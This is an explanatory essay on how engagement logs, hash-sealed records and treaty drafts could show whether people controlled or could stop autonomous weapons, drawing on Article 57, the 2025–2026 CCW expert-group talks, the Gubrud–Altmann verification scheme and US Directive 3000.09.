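# Verifying human control over autonomous weapons from engagement logs

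## Autonomous weapons, human supervision and the duty to suspend an attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator doing so. People still decide to activate it, and they normally limit what kinds of object it may attack, where and when. Within those limits, the weapon acts on its sensor readings and the target characteristics its makers and users have given it. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, and many military drones are not autonomous weapons.

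Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, but a human operator chooses its targets and commands each attack. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart because the same airframe may work either way, depending on its software and settings. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack.

Armed forces that use autonomous weapons often answer criticism by saying that a supervisor could have stopped the attack. They are claiming that a particular person, at a particular second, had a working means of stopping the weapon and enough time to use it. Checking this claim depends heavily on the engagement log, the time-stamped record of sensor data, displays, commands, link status and weapon actions in an engagement. An engagement is the sequence from the detection of a possible target to the weapon's effect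 on it.

### Approving attacks and supervising them

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a loop of detecting, deciding and firing. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the particular attack. A person "on the loop", the supervising operator, watches the weapon and can stop it but need not approve each attack.

The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing, which prevents the attack if the operator is in the loop but allows it if the operator is supervising. A shot with no recorded human command is therefore a fault or a breach of orders with an operator in the loop, but an ordinary engagement with a supervising operator.

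The Phalanx gun can fire with or without an operator's command. The US Navy has mounted it on ships since 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles, and it combines a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars. In manual mode, the system finds and tracks a target, and an operator gives the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system also evaluates the threat, opens fire, checks whether the target has been destroyed and ceases fire, while a sailor at a console can order it to hold. Crews have an automatic mode because an anti-ship missile crosses the gun's effective range in seconds. In 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx aboard the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri mistakenly shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected and survived.

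An interrupt is any means by which a person can hold, suspend or cancel an engagement already under way. The sailor's hold-fire control is one example, and an abort command sent by radio to a missile in flight is another. Every interrupt has a last abort point, the latest moment at which the command can still prevent the weapon's effect. A gun's last abort point comes when the round leaves the barrel, but a missile that accepts commands in flight can still be aborted after launch.

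US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in 2023, defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur. Because the definition concerns design, a weapon may meet it in every acceptance trial and still leave its supervisor unable to stop an attack when an enemy is jamming the radio link.

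### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the organisation called for such control over individual attacks, in response to the British government's assurance that its weapons would remain under human control. It argued that the assurance had little value until the government specified what kind of control it meant. Its papers that year listed components of meaningful human control: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. The list did not include a power to stop the attack later.

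Meaningful human control now commonly means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. States dispute what this requires because "enough" has no agreed measure and the amount of control a person needs plausibly varies with the setting. For example, a gun that fires at missiles over open sea raises fewer questions than a drone that searches a town for vehicles. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the diplomats working on a possible treaty settled for some years on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

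That formula left open when people must exercise the control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair of the talks asking delegations whether the term acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. The answer determines which records matter. If control consists of choices made before activation, most of the evidence for it lies in planning documents, test reports and orders, but if it consists of the ability to stop the weapon while it is operating, the evidence ought to be in the engagement log.

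### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

A live power to stop matters legally because of a rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in international armed conflicts. Article 57 of the Protocol deals with precautions in attack. Its paragraph 2(a) binds those who plan or decide upon an attack, who must, among other things, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Paragraph 2(b) applies once the attack is in motion. The attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that:

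- the objective is not a military one;
- the objective has special protection, as a hospital does; or
- the attack may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Targets can lose their military character between planning and impact. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target because of its use, and it stopped being one when that use ended. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature, so it is much less likely to lose that status. For that reason the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature,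 which would also reduce how often anyone had to suspend an attack.

The word "apparent" means that some fact about the particular target or attack must come to light before the duty applies. A general awareness that weapons sometimes err is not enough. The paragraph does not specify to whom the fact must become apparent. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interpreted the rule as applying to planners and commanders, but primarily to those who carry out the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. It also declared that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which rules out judging them by what investigators learn afterwards.

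This scheme is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. In an ordinary air strike, the pilot may see the ambulance drive up. An autonomous weapon's sensors may register the ambulance without anything becoming apparent to a human being, and the law places its duties on states and people, not machines. A supervising operator partly solves this problem, provided that the console displays the relevant fact and the operator understands it. A commander probably could not avoid the duty by arranging for nobody to watch, because Article 57 also obliges armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and deliberately choosing not to know is hard to reconcile with that obligation. But the breach would then lie in the arrangement, made well before the engagement began.

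Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the Protocol. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law nevertheless treats a version of the rule as binding on all states. Under that version, each party to a conflict must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, so compliance depends partly on what was practically possible at the time.

### What the expert group wrote about deactivation

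States have discussed rules specific to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

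The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* lists measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. They include a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. States should also ensure that timely deactivation is possible "and/or" that the systems have mechanisms to destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves.

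Because the item says "and/or", a state could meet it with a drone that accepts no commands after launch, as long as the drone disables itself when its batteries run low or a timer expires. Such a mechanism limits how long the danger lasts, but it is not an interrupt, because nobody can use it to call off an attack on a bus that has just filled with schoolchildren. The word "should" weakens the item further.

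The December draft uses firmer wording on incidents: states "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and respond to incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. The requirement is narrow because the mechanisms are internal, so each state would investigate itself. The draft does not mention engagement logs, so each state would also decide what to record, how long to keep it and whom to show it to.

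Drafts in 2026 came closer to the question of records. By July the text required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which ICRC counted among the provisions that delegations must keep. According to UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with no official standing, the United Kingdom's delegate explained during the debate in the group's last week that engineers use "traceable" to mean an ability to track and reconstruct a system's lifecycle, the origins of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs. A weapon without detailed records could hardly meet that description. The United Kingdom still proposed to drop the word and refer only to explainability, which it said would be clearer.

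Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, identified the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon as one of the components of human control in paragraph 36 of the draft and urged states to retain it. Two days later the chair circulated a revision. According to the UN transcript of that session, he told delegates that paragraph 46 now held only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That paragraph appears, from its place in the sequence, to be the one on investigating incidents. The revision also changed the phrase about human judgement and control to "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

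The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, international law beyond humanitarian law, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, in part at the insistence of Russia and the United States. Its list of deletions does not include deactivation. The chair, presenting the adopted report in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, described a requirement of control and human judgement together with "relevant measures", and further measures on responsibility and accountability. The deactivation item therefore probably survived in some form, but neither account shows whether it still contained "and/or". The investigation item had already been cut back the day before adoption. For logs, the clearest change is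 the loss of traceability, the only term from which a state or a court might have argued for a duty to keep records.

According to the UN transcript, the chair clarified for the record on the final day, before adoption, that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode seems to fall within the definition even while its crew keeps it in manual. Classifying a weapon as autonomous would then not show who fired a particular shot, so investigators would have to establish from the records which mode the crew had selected.

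Anews reported that the Review Conference of November 2026 gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the delegates settled on the word "develop" because some of them objected to "negotiate".

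### What an engagement log contains

With no international format for engagement logs, contents vary from one weapon to another, and armed forces seldom publish the details. A log full enough to reconstruct a supervised engagement would typically hold:

- the settings at activation, including the mode, the software version, the permitted target types, the limits of area and time, and the identity of the person who activated the weapon;
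- sensor data and the tracks that the software built from them, with each object's position, speed and classification;
- what the operator's console displayed, including warnings, and when;
- the operator's inputs, such as acknowledgements, changes of mode and hold or abort commands;
- the state of the communication link, including delays, lost messages and confirmations of receipt;
- the weapon's own actions, from target selection and arming to firing, and any sensor evidence of the effect.

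Each log entry needs a timestamp, because the operator's responsibility often depends on the order of events. An operator may be at fault for ignoring a warning that appeared two seconds before the shot, but not one that appeared two seconds after it.

Investigators were using records of this kind long before the present debate. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. People made the decision to attack, so the engagement was not autonomous, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data. Members of the crew had reported an aircraft descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those reports with the recordings and found that the airliner had been climbing all along. The recordings did not explain why trained sailors had believed the opposite, so the inquiry had to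 rely on testimony and expert opinion on stress.

### Three questions to keep apart

"A supervisor could have stopped it" runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Did an interrupt exist?
- Did it work at that moment?
- Could the operator have used it in time?

Whether an interrupt existed depends mainly on the weapon's design and configuration. Engineers can inspect the console and the software, and the settings in the log should show whether the crew had enabled the function. The CCW drafts cover little more than whether an interrupt exists. A state could show a visiting delegation that its weapon has an abort command, but the delegation would still know nothing about any particular attack.

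Whether the abort command worked at the moment of the attack depends on conditions that can change within seconds. Terrain or jamming may have cut any radio link it needs, or the console may have frozen. Link records and automatic self-tests are the relevant evidence, and they are stronger the closer they are to the time of the attack, so a test passed hours earlier is weak evidence.

Whether the operator could have used the interrupt in time depends on the time margin, which is the time between the operator's first adequate warning and the last abort point, minus all machine, link and human delays. If the margin is zero or negative, even a perfectly functioning interrupt could not have prevented the effect. A log can supply the two end points and some of the delays, but whether a warning was "adequate" is a judgement about what a person could have understood from the display. The word "apparent"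 in Article 57(2)(b) raises the same issue. On the British reading, an operator who had no practical possibility of suspending the attack had no duty to suspend it, and any legal fault would have to lie with the people who designed the arrangement or chose to activate the weapon under it.

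## The view that secure records can prove human control

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann developed the most detailed scheme for proving from records that a person controlled an attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons and allow remotely operated ones. Armed forces would keep sealed records of every attack by an uncrewed weapon, so that inspectors could later confirm that a person had ordered it. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann updated the scheme and listed the work still to do.

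### Why inspectors cannot clear a weapon in advance

Under earlier arms control treaties, inspectors mostly counted and measured objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked similar from the outside. The two carried different warheads, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that experts developed equipment to distinguish them by their neutron emissions.

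This kind of inspection would work for a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings are visible. Altmann thinks such a ban would be best for international security but that it is too late for one, since around 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft. A treaty that states might sign would have to permit remotely operated weapons and prohibit autonomous ones, but the same vehicle can be either.

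Some remotely operated weapons may already do most of what an autonomous weapon does. Their software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, then waits for a person's signal to attack. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, wrote in 2017 that the only difference between the two kinds of weapon may be a checkbox on a screen.

Inspectors could in principle read the control software, but Gubrud and Altmann expected states to reject this as far too intrusive. Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a state that did agree could supply code that was hard to interpret or deliberately obscured. Even if inspectors found no violation, this would prove little, because technicians could load a different version within minutes of their departure. If the hardware includes neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, the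 vehicle is presumably autonomous, but a vehicle with a link may still be able to attack without using it.

This argument applies to individual weapons, but a large programme would be harder to hide. Gubrud and Altmann expected militarily potent autonomous weapons to need so much testing under full autonomous control that other states would probably notice. Simple weapons may need much less testing. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) noted that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. It also concluded that inspectors should concentrate on how weapons behave in combat, since they can learn so little from production.

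Faced with the same difficulty, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Gubrud instead proposed changing what a state has to prove. A state cannot show that its drone has no hidden mode, but it may be able to show that a particular person ordered a particular attack. If it can do so for every attack inspectors ask about, a hidden mode matters less, because using it would risk exposure.

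### What the console and the weapon record

In a hypothetical engagement, an operator in a control station is flying an armed drone 150 km away. At 14:05:48.0 she selects a howitzer on her screen, and at 14:06:05.2 she gives the command to fire. The command takes 0.4 seconds to reach the drone and the missile takes another 0.5 seconds to leave its rail, so it launches at 14:06:06.1.

One set of equipment at the console records everything the operator sees, including the drone's video and any other data on display. A camera films the console and her hands on the controls. The record also contains the commands the console received and codes identifying the operator and the commander under whose authority she acted. Gubrud and Altmann suggested storing these codes in physical keys that both people must guard at all times and without which the weapon will not operate.

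The camera is there because an entry in a data file does not show who made it. Software could generate the words "fire command" as easily as a person. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aimed for an evidence trail that would be hard to forge. In the example, a forger would need a film of a hand pressing the fire control at 14:06:05.2, a command entry with the same time and the key of a named officer, all consistent.

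They also wanted the treaty to set standards for the controls and for the people using them. It might require operators to take one unmistakable action to select a target whenever the screen shows several candidates, and another to start the attack. It might prohibit control through a brain-computer interface, presumably because that leaves no visible action. The commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. The recording of the display can be used to check this last requirement, because it shows whether the commander had a clear picture of the howitzer or only a symbol marked "hostile".

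The primary record of the engagement is a short segment of this data. In the 2013 version, it covers the selection and firing commands and the moments before them. Altmann later extended it to shortly after the firing command. For the howitzer, it might run from 14:05:40.0 to 14:06:10.2.

A second recorder is on the drone. It detects the launch through its own sensors, a signal from the weapon, or both, and stores the time along with data the weapon generated. Both full records belong to the state that carried out the attack.

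### How a hash seals a record

A state that keeps its own records could edit them before anyone asks to see them, and the hashes are meant to expose such edits. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single bit produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code.

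Outsiders also cannot practically recover the file from its code unless they can guess what the file contains. If a record held only "fired" or "held fire", anyone could hash both and see which code matched. Video contains too much random detail to guess. For shorter records, engineers can add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

In the example, the console closes its record at 14:06:10.2 and computes the hash. A glass box stores this hash and the time of the firing command, 14:06:05.2. Gubrud and Altmann called the pair a "use of force identifier". The box is called "glass" because its hardware and software are public, so inspectors know how it works and the state knows what it discloses. Another glass box on the drone stores the launch time and a hash of the weapon's own data.

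Once the video is sealed with a hash, the state cannot change a frame without producing a mismatch. Hashing cannot show whether the state altered the video before then, whether the camera filmed a real operator, or whether the equipment recorded every attack.

### What the times and the radio link show

Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the drone. The identifier arrives at 14:06:10.6, 4.5 seconds after the launch. The drone now carries the times of both the command and the shot.

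The command can have caused the shot only if its recorded time is earlier. Suppose the drone fired by itself at 14:06:03.0, and the operator then pressed the fire control at 14:06:05.2 to make it look as if a human had ordered the shot. The records from the two boxes would reveal the deception, because they would show the command 2.2 seconds after the shot.

Gubrud and Altmann asked only for the right order, but the size of the gap is also informative. The 0.9-second gap in the example matches the known delays of the link and the launcher. A gap of 0.1 seconds would be suspicious, because the command could not have reached the drone that quickly. Both checks require the clocks in the two boxes to agree to within about a tenth of a second in this example.

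A plausible gap between the command and the shot does not prove that the command caused the shot. If the drone was already set to fire by itself at 14:06:06.1 and the operator happened to press the control just before, the log would contain the same two times. To rule this out, inspectors would need the weapon's own data, which should show the command arriving at 14:06:05.6 and the firing sequence starting in response.

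The identifier's presence on the drone also shows that this console was in contact with this weapon, which Gubrud and Altmann took as evidence of a link at the time of the engagement. But it shows only that the link was working at 14:06:10.6. A link that failed at launch and recovered four seconds later would leave the same trace.

### How the treaty body checks an attack

The treaty body would keep a register of all remotely operated weapons. Its inspectors would visit periodically to download the stored codes and confirm that the state had installed the glass boxes properly and that they worked. For more frequent collection, Altmann suggested that control stations send their codes to a national server, which the treaty body could read through a secure channel.

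Suppose the inspectors collect the howitzer codes three weeks after the attack. Seven months later, the other side alleges that the drone chose its target by itself, and the treaty body asks for the original records. The state hands them over, and the treaty body applies the same hash function to them. If the new codes match the ones in its database, the files are the ones the equipment sealed on the day of the attack. Inspectors can then watch the operator's hands, look at what was on her screen and compare the times. If the codes differ, the state has to explain why the files are not the ones the equipment sealed.

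Altmann expected the request to come months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year. The treaty body could pick attacks at random or respond to suspicious signs, such as a battlefield reaction that seems too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. Kallenborn proposed similar signs but cautioned that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look like a coordinated swarm even though none of them is choosing targets.

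The state may want to show the inspectors only part of a record. Gubrud and Altmann said it could reveal verified details selectively, but a single hash over the whole file does not permit this, because the inspector needs every bit of the file to recompute the code. A hash tree, a standard technique in cryptography, would solve the problem. The console would split the record into short segments, hash each one and combine the hashes into one overall code. Later, the state could hand over only the eight seconds around the firing command, plus the hashes that connect them to the overall code. The inspector could confirm that the eight seconds belong to the sealed record without seeing the rest.

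Weapons that explode on their targets need a different arrangement because the onboard recorder is destroyed. Altmann proposed that such a weapon immediately send its pre-attack information to the control station, which would compute and store both hashes. If the operator had attacked the howitzer with an exploding drone, the drone's record would consist of whatever it had transmitted before impact.

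This weakens the evidence in two ways. Both hashes now come from equipment in one place under the state's control, so inspectors can no longer compare hashes from two separate boxes. The weapon's record also depends on the radio link, which an enemy may be jamming. Altmann listed rules for these weapons among the things researchers still have to devise. Such rules matter a great deal in practice because, according to Kallenborn, Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, many of them designed to explode on impact.

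### Why states might accept the scheme

Gubrud and Altmann assumed that states would tolerate on-site inspections, monitoring devices with openly known functions and some data sharing, as long as these revealed strictly limited information and did not cost too much. Much of the design follows from that assumption. States keep the video, the sensor data and the technical details of the weapon. The treaty body routinely receives only codes and times, and it sees original records only when it asks about a specific attack.

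The delay serves the same purpose. Altmann rejected real-time monitoring because it could impede military action and let the enemy obtain useful information about the fighting. After several months, footage of one attack on a howitzer has probably lost most of its military value, though it may still show how well the drone's camera works.

Altmann considered the extra cost of secure records negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. He argued that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. They would have to add hashing software, the glass boxes and a means of reading them out, but suitable software is already widely used. His view of the cost seems right for a large drone with a permanent control station. It is less obviously right for a cheap drone that flies once, because even a small recorder and a secure clock could be a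 noticeable part of the price.

A thief who broke into the treaty body's database could learn when each registered console had fired and how often, because the times are stored beside the hash codes. Gubrud and Altmann also claimed that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the codes. An enemy might well want the firing times during a war. The treaty body could reduce the risk by collecting the codes less often, but the state would then hold them for longer.

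In return, a state could refute false allegations and encourage others to comply. Gubrud thought the prospect of an inquiry would be a sufficient deterrent, since a state would have to weigh certain risks of exposure against uncertain military benefits. States could begin without a treaty. Altmann suggested that a trusted intermediary might hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. He regarded political will as the main obstacle. Even if the method works, states may not open their records to outsiders.

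### Proving a command and proving a power to stop

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to show that a human command preceded an attack. They said explicitly that the operator had to be "in the loop", not just "on the loop". The scheme does not test an armed force's claim that its supervisor could have stopped an autonomous weapon.

The difference becomes clear if the same drone attacks the same howitzer as an autonomous weapon. At 14:05:48.0 the operator, now only a supervisor, sees the software mark the howitzer as its target. She agrees with the choice and does nothing, and the drone fires at 14:06:06.1. Its glass box stores the time of the launch. The console has no firing command to time-stamp, so it sends no identifier. Under the proposed treaty, an inspector would take this as the record of an illegal autonomous attack. The record would be the same if the supervisor had been asleep,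 or if her hold-fire control had stopped working an hour earlier.

Engineers could change the trigger so that the console seals a record at every launch, with or without a command. Inspectors would then at least see whether the supervisor was at her post and what her screen displayed. A camera can film a command, but whether she could have stopped a launch depends on what would have happened if she had acted. When she does not act, the record has to show that her interrupt worked at that moment and that she had time to use it.

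The identifier that the console sends to the drone comes close to showing that an interrupt would have worked, because an abort command would travel in the same direction. In the example, however, the identifier arrives 4.5 seconds after the launch. If the missile accepts no commands in flight, the last abort point has passed by then, and the identifier does not show whether the link was working when the supervisor needed it. Regular test messages before the launch, with replies from the weapon, would be better evidence.

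JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) ranks the ability to "cancel, suspend and modify attacks" below constant direct control on a scale of human intervention. This lesser form of control is harder to prove. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for auditing autonomous systems that defend computer networks, has separate requirements for logs that reveal tampering and for a qualified person who can both understand and override an action within a set time. A system could easily meet the first requirement and fail the second.

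The question of a human's power to stop a weapon arises in Gubrud and Altmann's proposal because they exempted some defensive weapons from the ban. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, written evidence to a subcommittee of the German parliament, Altmann (2019) explained that a treaty would have to exempt such weapons expressly, because a definition based on what a weapon can do without human intervention also covers close-in defence systems such as the Phalanx. He estimated that a supersonic missile covers 5 km in about seven seconds.

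The 2013 exemption covered only systems that intercept missiles and artillery shells to defend vehicles or places with people in them, where human reactions are too slow. If a person did have time to react, the system should wait for a human decision until safety compelled an automatic response. It must never attack people autonomously. Gubrud and Altmann also suggested that the weapon should, to the greatest extent feasible, give its supervisor adequate information and "maximum time and opportunity to abort" a mistaken engagement.

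They intended the technical safeguards to cover these exempted weapons too, and to verify that an accountable operator controlled them. Yet every step they described starts from a command to attack. They did not explain how inspectors could tell from a record that the supervisor had the maximum feasible time, or what they should compare that time with. "Maximum" is a difficult standard because a designer can nearly always give the supervisor another second by accepting a greater risk that the missile gets through.

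In 2013 they thought such exemptions would not be particularly difficult to verify if the treaty defined them clearly and narrowly. By 2024 Altmann was more cautious, writing that researchers should still investigate how to include automatic close-in defence systems. Altmann and Sauer had meanwhile described glass boxes that would record all sensor and control data exchanged with "human operators or supervisors". This would preserve more of the relevant evidence, but they did not say how an inspector could use that data to establish that the supervisor could have intervened.

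### Work since 2024

Altmann called for simulations of the glass boxes, a systematic study of cheating, and later hardware tests with states. As a model, he cited the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. No one appears to have published a test or prototype of his scheme since then, so its reliability under jamming, clock errors or deliberate fraud remains unknown. The newer relevant proposals come from neighbouring fields.

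Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied AI chips with an added security processor that can let others verify what the chip has done, or block it from breaking agreed rules. They focused on data centres but also considered drones. States might use such chips to show one another that their drones require a human in the loop. If this worked, a state could no longer switch modes unnoticed, which would answer part of the objection to advance inspection.

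Aarne and Petrie called the idea "still quite speculative". If the chip only reported on the drone's behaviour, a state could stop verifying at any moment. A chip that enforced rules would be more reassuring, but the state might replace it with an unrestricted one when war broke out. They also left open how to translate arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check. A rule such as "Do not fire without a command from the console" looks feasible, but "Do not fire unless the supervisor has had a real chance to object" is much harder to write down because it depends on what the supervisor could have noticed and understood.

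*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) addresses military devices that operate out of contact with their headquarters. Before launch, the device receives machine-readable rules, reviewed by a legal officer and based on the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. When it reconnects, it returns records of how it applied those rules, each linked to the rules package in use at the time. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Such records could show whether a device had followed its instructions, but not that anyone could have stopped it while it was out of contact. During that time, the only human control over it is the instructions it received before launch.

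## The view that control is exercised before the weapon is activated

Many governments think people control an autonomous weapon mainly by designing and testing it, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long, and by deciding whether to activate it. They would therefore not call a weapon uncontrolled merely because it is out of contact. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, yet few people would say the crew has no control over its fire. An autonomous weapon that people cannot interrupt could be under human control in a similar way.

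Activating an autonomous weapon is only partly like firing artillery. A gun crew normally aims at a particular place, and the shell lands within a minute or two. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may know only the type of target and the area, and the attack may come hours later.

### How limits work

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to search for enemy howitzers and cannot contact it after launch. She allows it to make at most one attack, only against self-propelled howitzers, inside a 6 km by 4 km rectangle, between 13:30 and 14:15. Her control depends on whether the drone keeps to these limits and whether they are narrow enough to make its behaviour within them acceptable.

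Test results help with the second point. If the drone's software mistook 4 of 2,000 civilian trucks for howitzers in trials, its error rate *p* was 0.002. If the drone examines *n* trucks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 1% with five trucks in the rectangle and about 63% with 500.

The drone and its test report are the same in both cases, but the traffic differs, so the officer's control over the drone's effects depends partly on what she knew about the area. A smaller rectangle or a shorter mission would reduce the number of trucks the drone examines. The limit of one attack would prevent a second mistake but would not make the first less likely. All of this assumes that the trucks look much like those in the trials, which may not be true if there is smoke, snow or enemy decoys.

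### The debate of August and September 2026

At the CCW expert group's last session, the chair's revised draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", as long as they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. Ireland proposed instead that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Quotations from the debate come from the automatic UN transcripts, one of which renders "LAWS" as "loss", so they may differ from the delegations' written statements.

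Singapore objected that the Irish wording seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably could not intervene meaningfully while the system operates.

This is a good argument against requiring an interrupt in every engagement, but it does not rule out control between engagements. A ship's crew may have no time to call off a shot at an incoming missile, but they can switch the gun to manual before the ship's helicopter takes off. Mode changes in the log would show whether the crew ever did so.

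Finland also wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack, but added that an autonomous weapon's software still can. For example, a drone might turn away if its camera detected a red cross. Such software could protect civilians better than a distant supervisor would, but it is not an interrupt, because no person decides to stop the attack. The evidence for this safeguard would be test results and logs of attacks that the weapon abandoned.

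Israel opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuing control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people could instead exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and decisions about activation. Israel also objected to "provided they determine", because it might require a person to make a determination for each use. It wanted the text to address whether the use was lawful, not how people reached their decisions. Israel's position goes further than Singapore's objection, because under it a state might not have to show that anyone had assessed the particular mission.

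On the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye similarly said that references to control and human judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, an activation order would have to specify whether the weapon may defend itself and against what. Otherwise an auditor could not distinguish self-protection from a breach of the target limits.

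The ICRC agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. It said people must instead control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. On this basis, it argued for firmer rules. It regarded limits on target types, duration and area as mandatory for every autonomous weapon, and it asked the group to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the revised draft had dropped. Nigeria and Norway also wanted that limit restored, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. In announcing its working paper, the ICRC also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

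Israel and the ICRC both accepted indirect control but disagreed about what it obliges a state to do. Israel described the limits as practical tools that states "can" use "where appropriate". An auditor would know which limits to look for only under the ICRC's approach. Even then, the auditor could not use the ICRC's list to judge whether an area was too wide or a duration too long because, as the ICRC's delegate acknowledged, the draft set no maximum for either.

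### US Directive 3000.09

The United States has written much of this view into its policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

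The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the new version for leaving ambiguities from 2012 unresolved. The United States had defended the word in a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, explaining that the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service interprets human judgement here as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control of it. This position is coherent, but an auditor cannot check a log against an undefined standard.

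A second rule, which is easier to check, requires the weapon to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. A drone out of contact with its operator can only terminate the engagement. The rule protects people from a weapon that leaves the intended area or stays active too long, but it does not help if circumstances inside the area change before the time limit expires.

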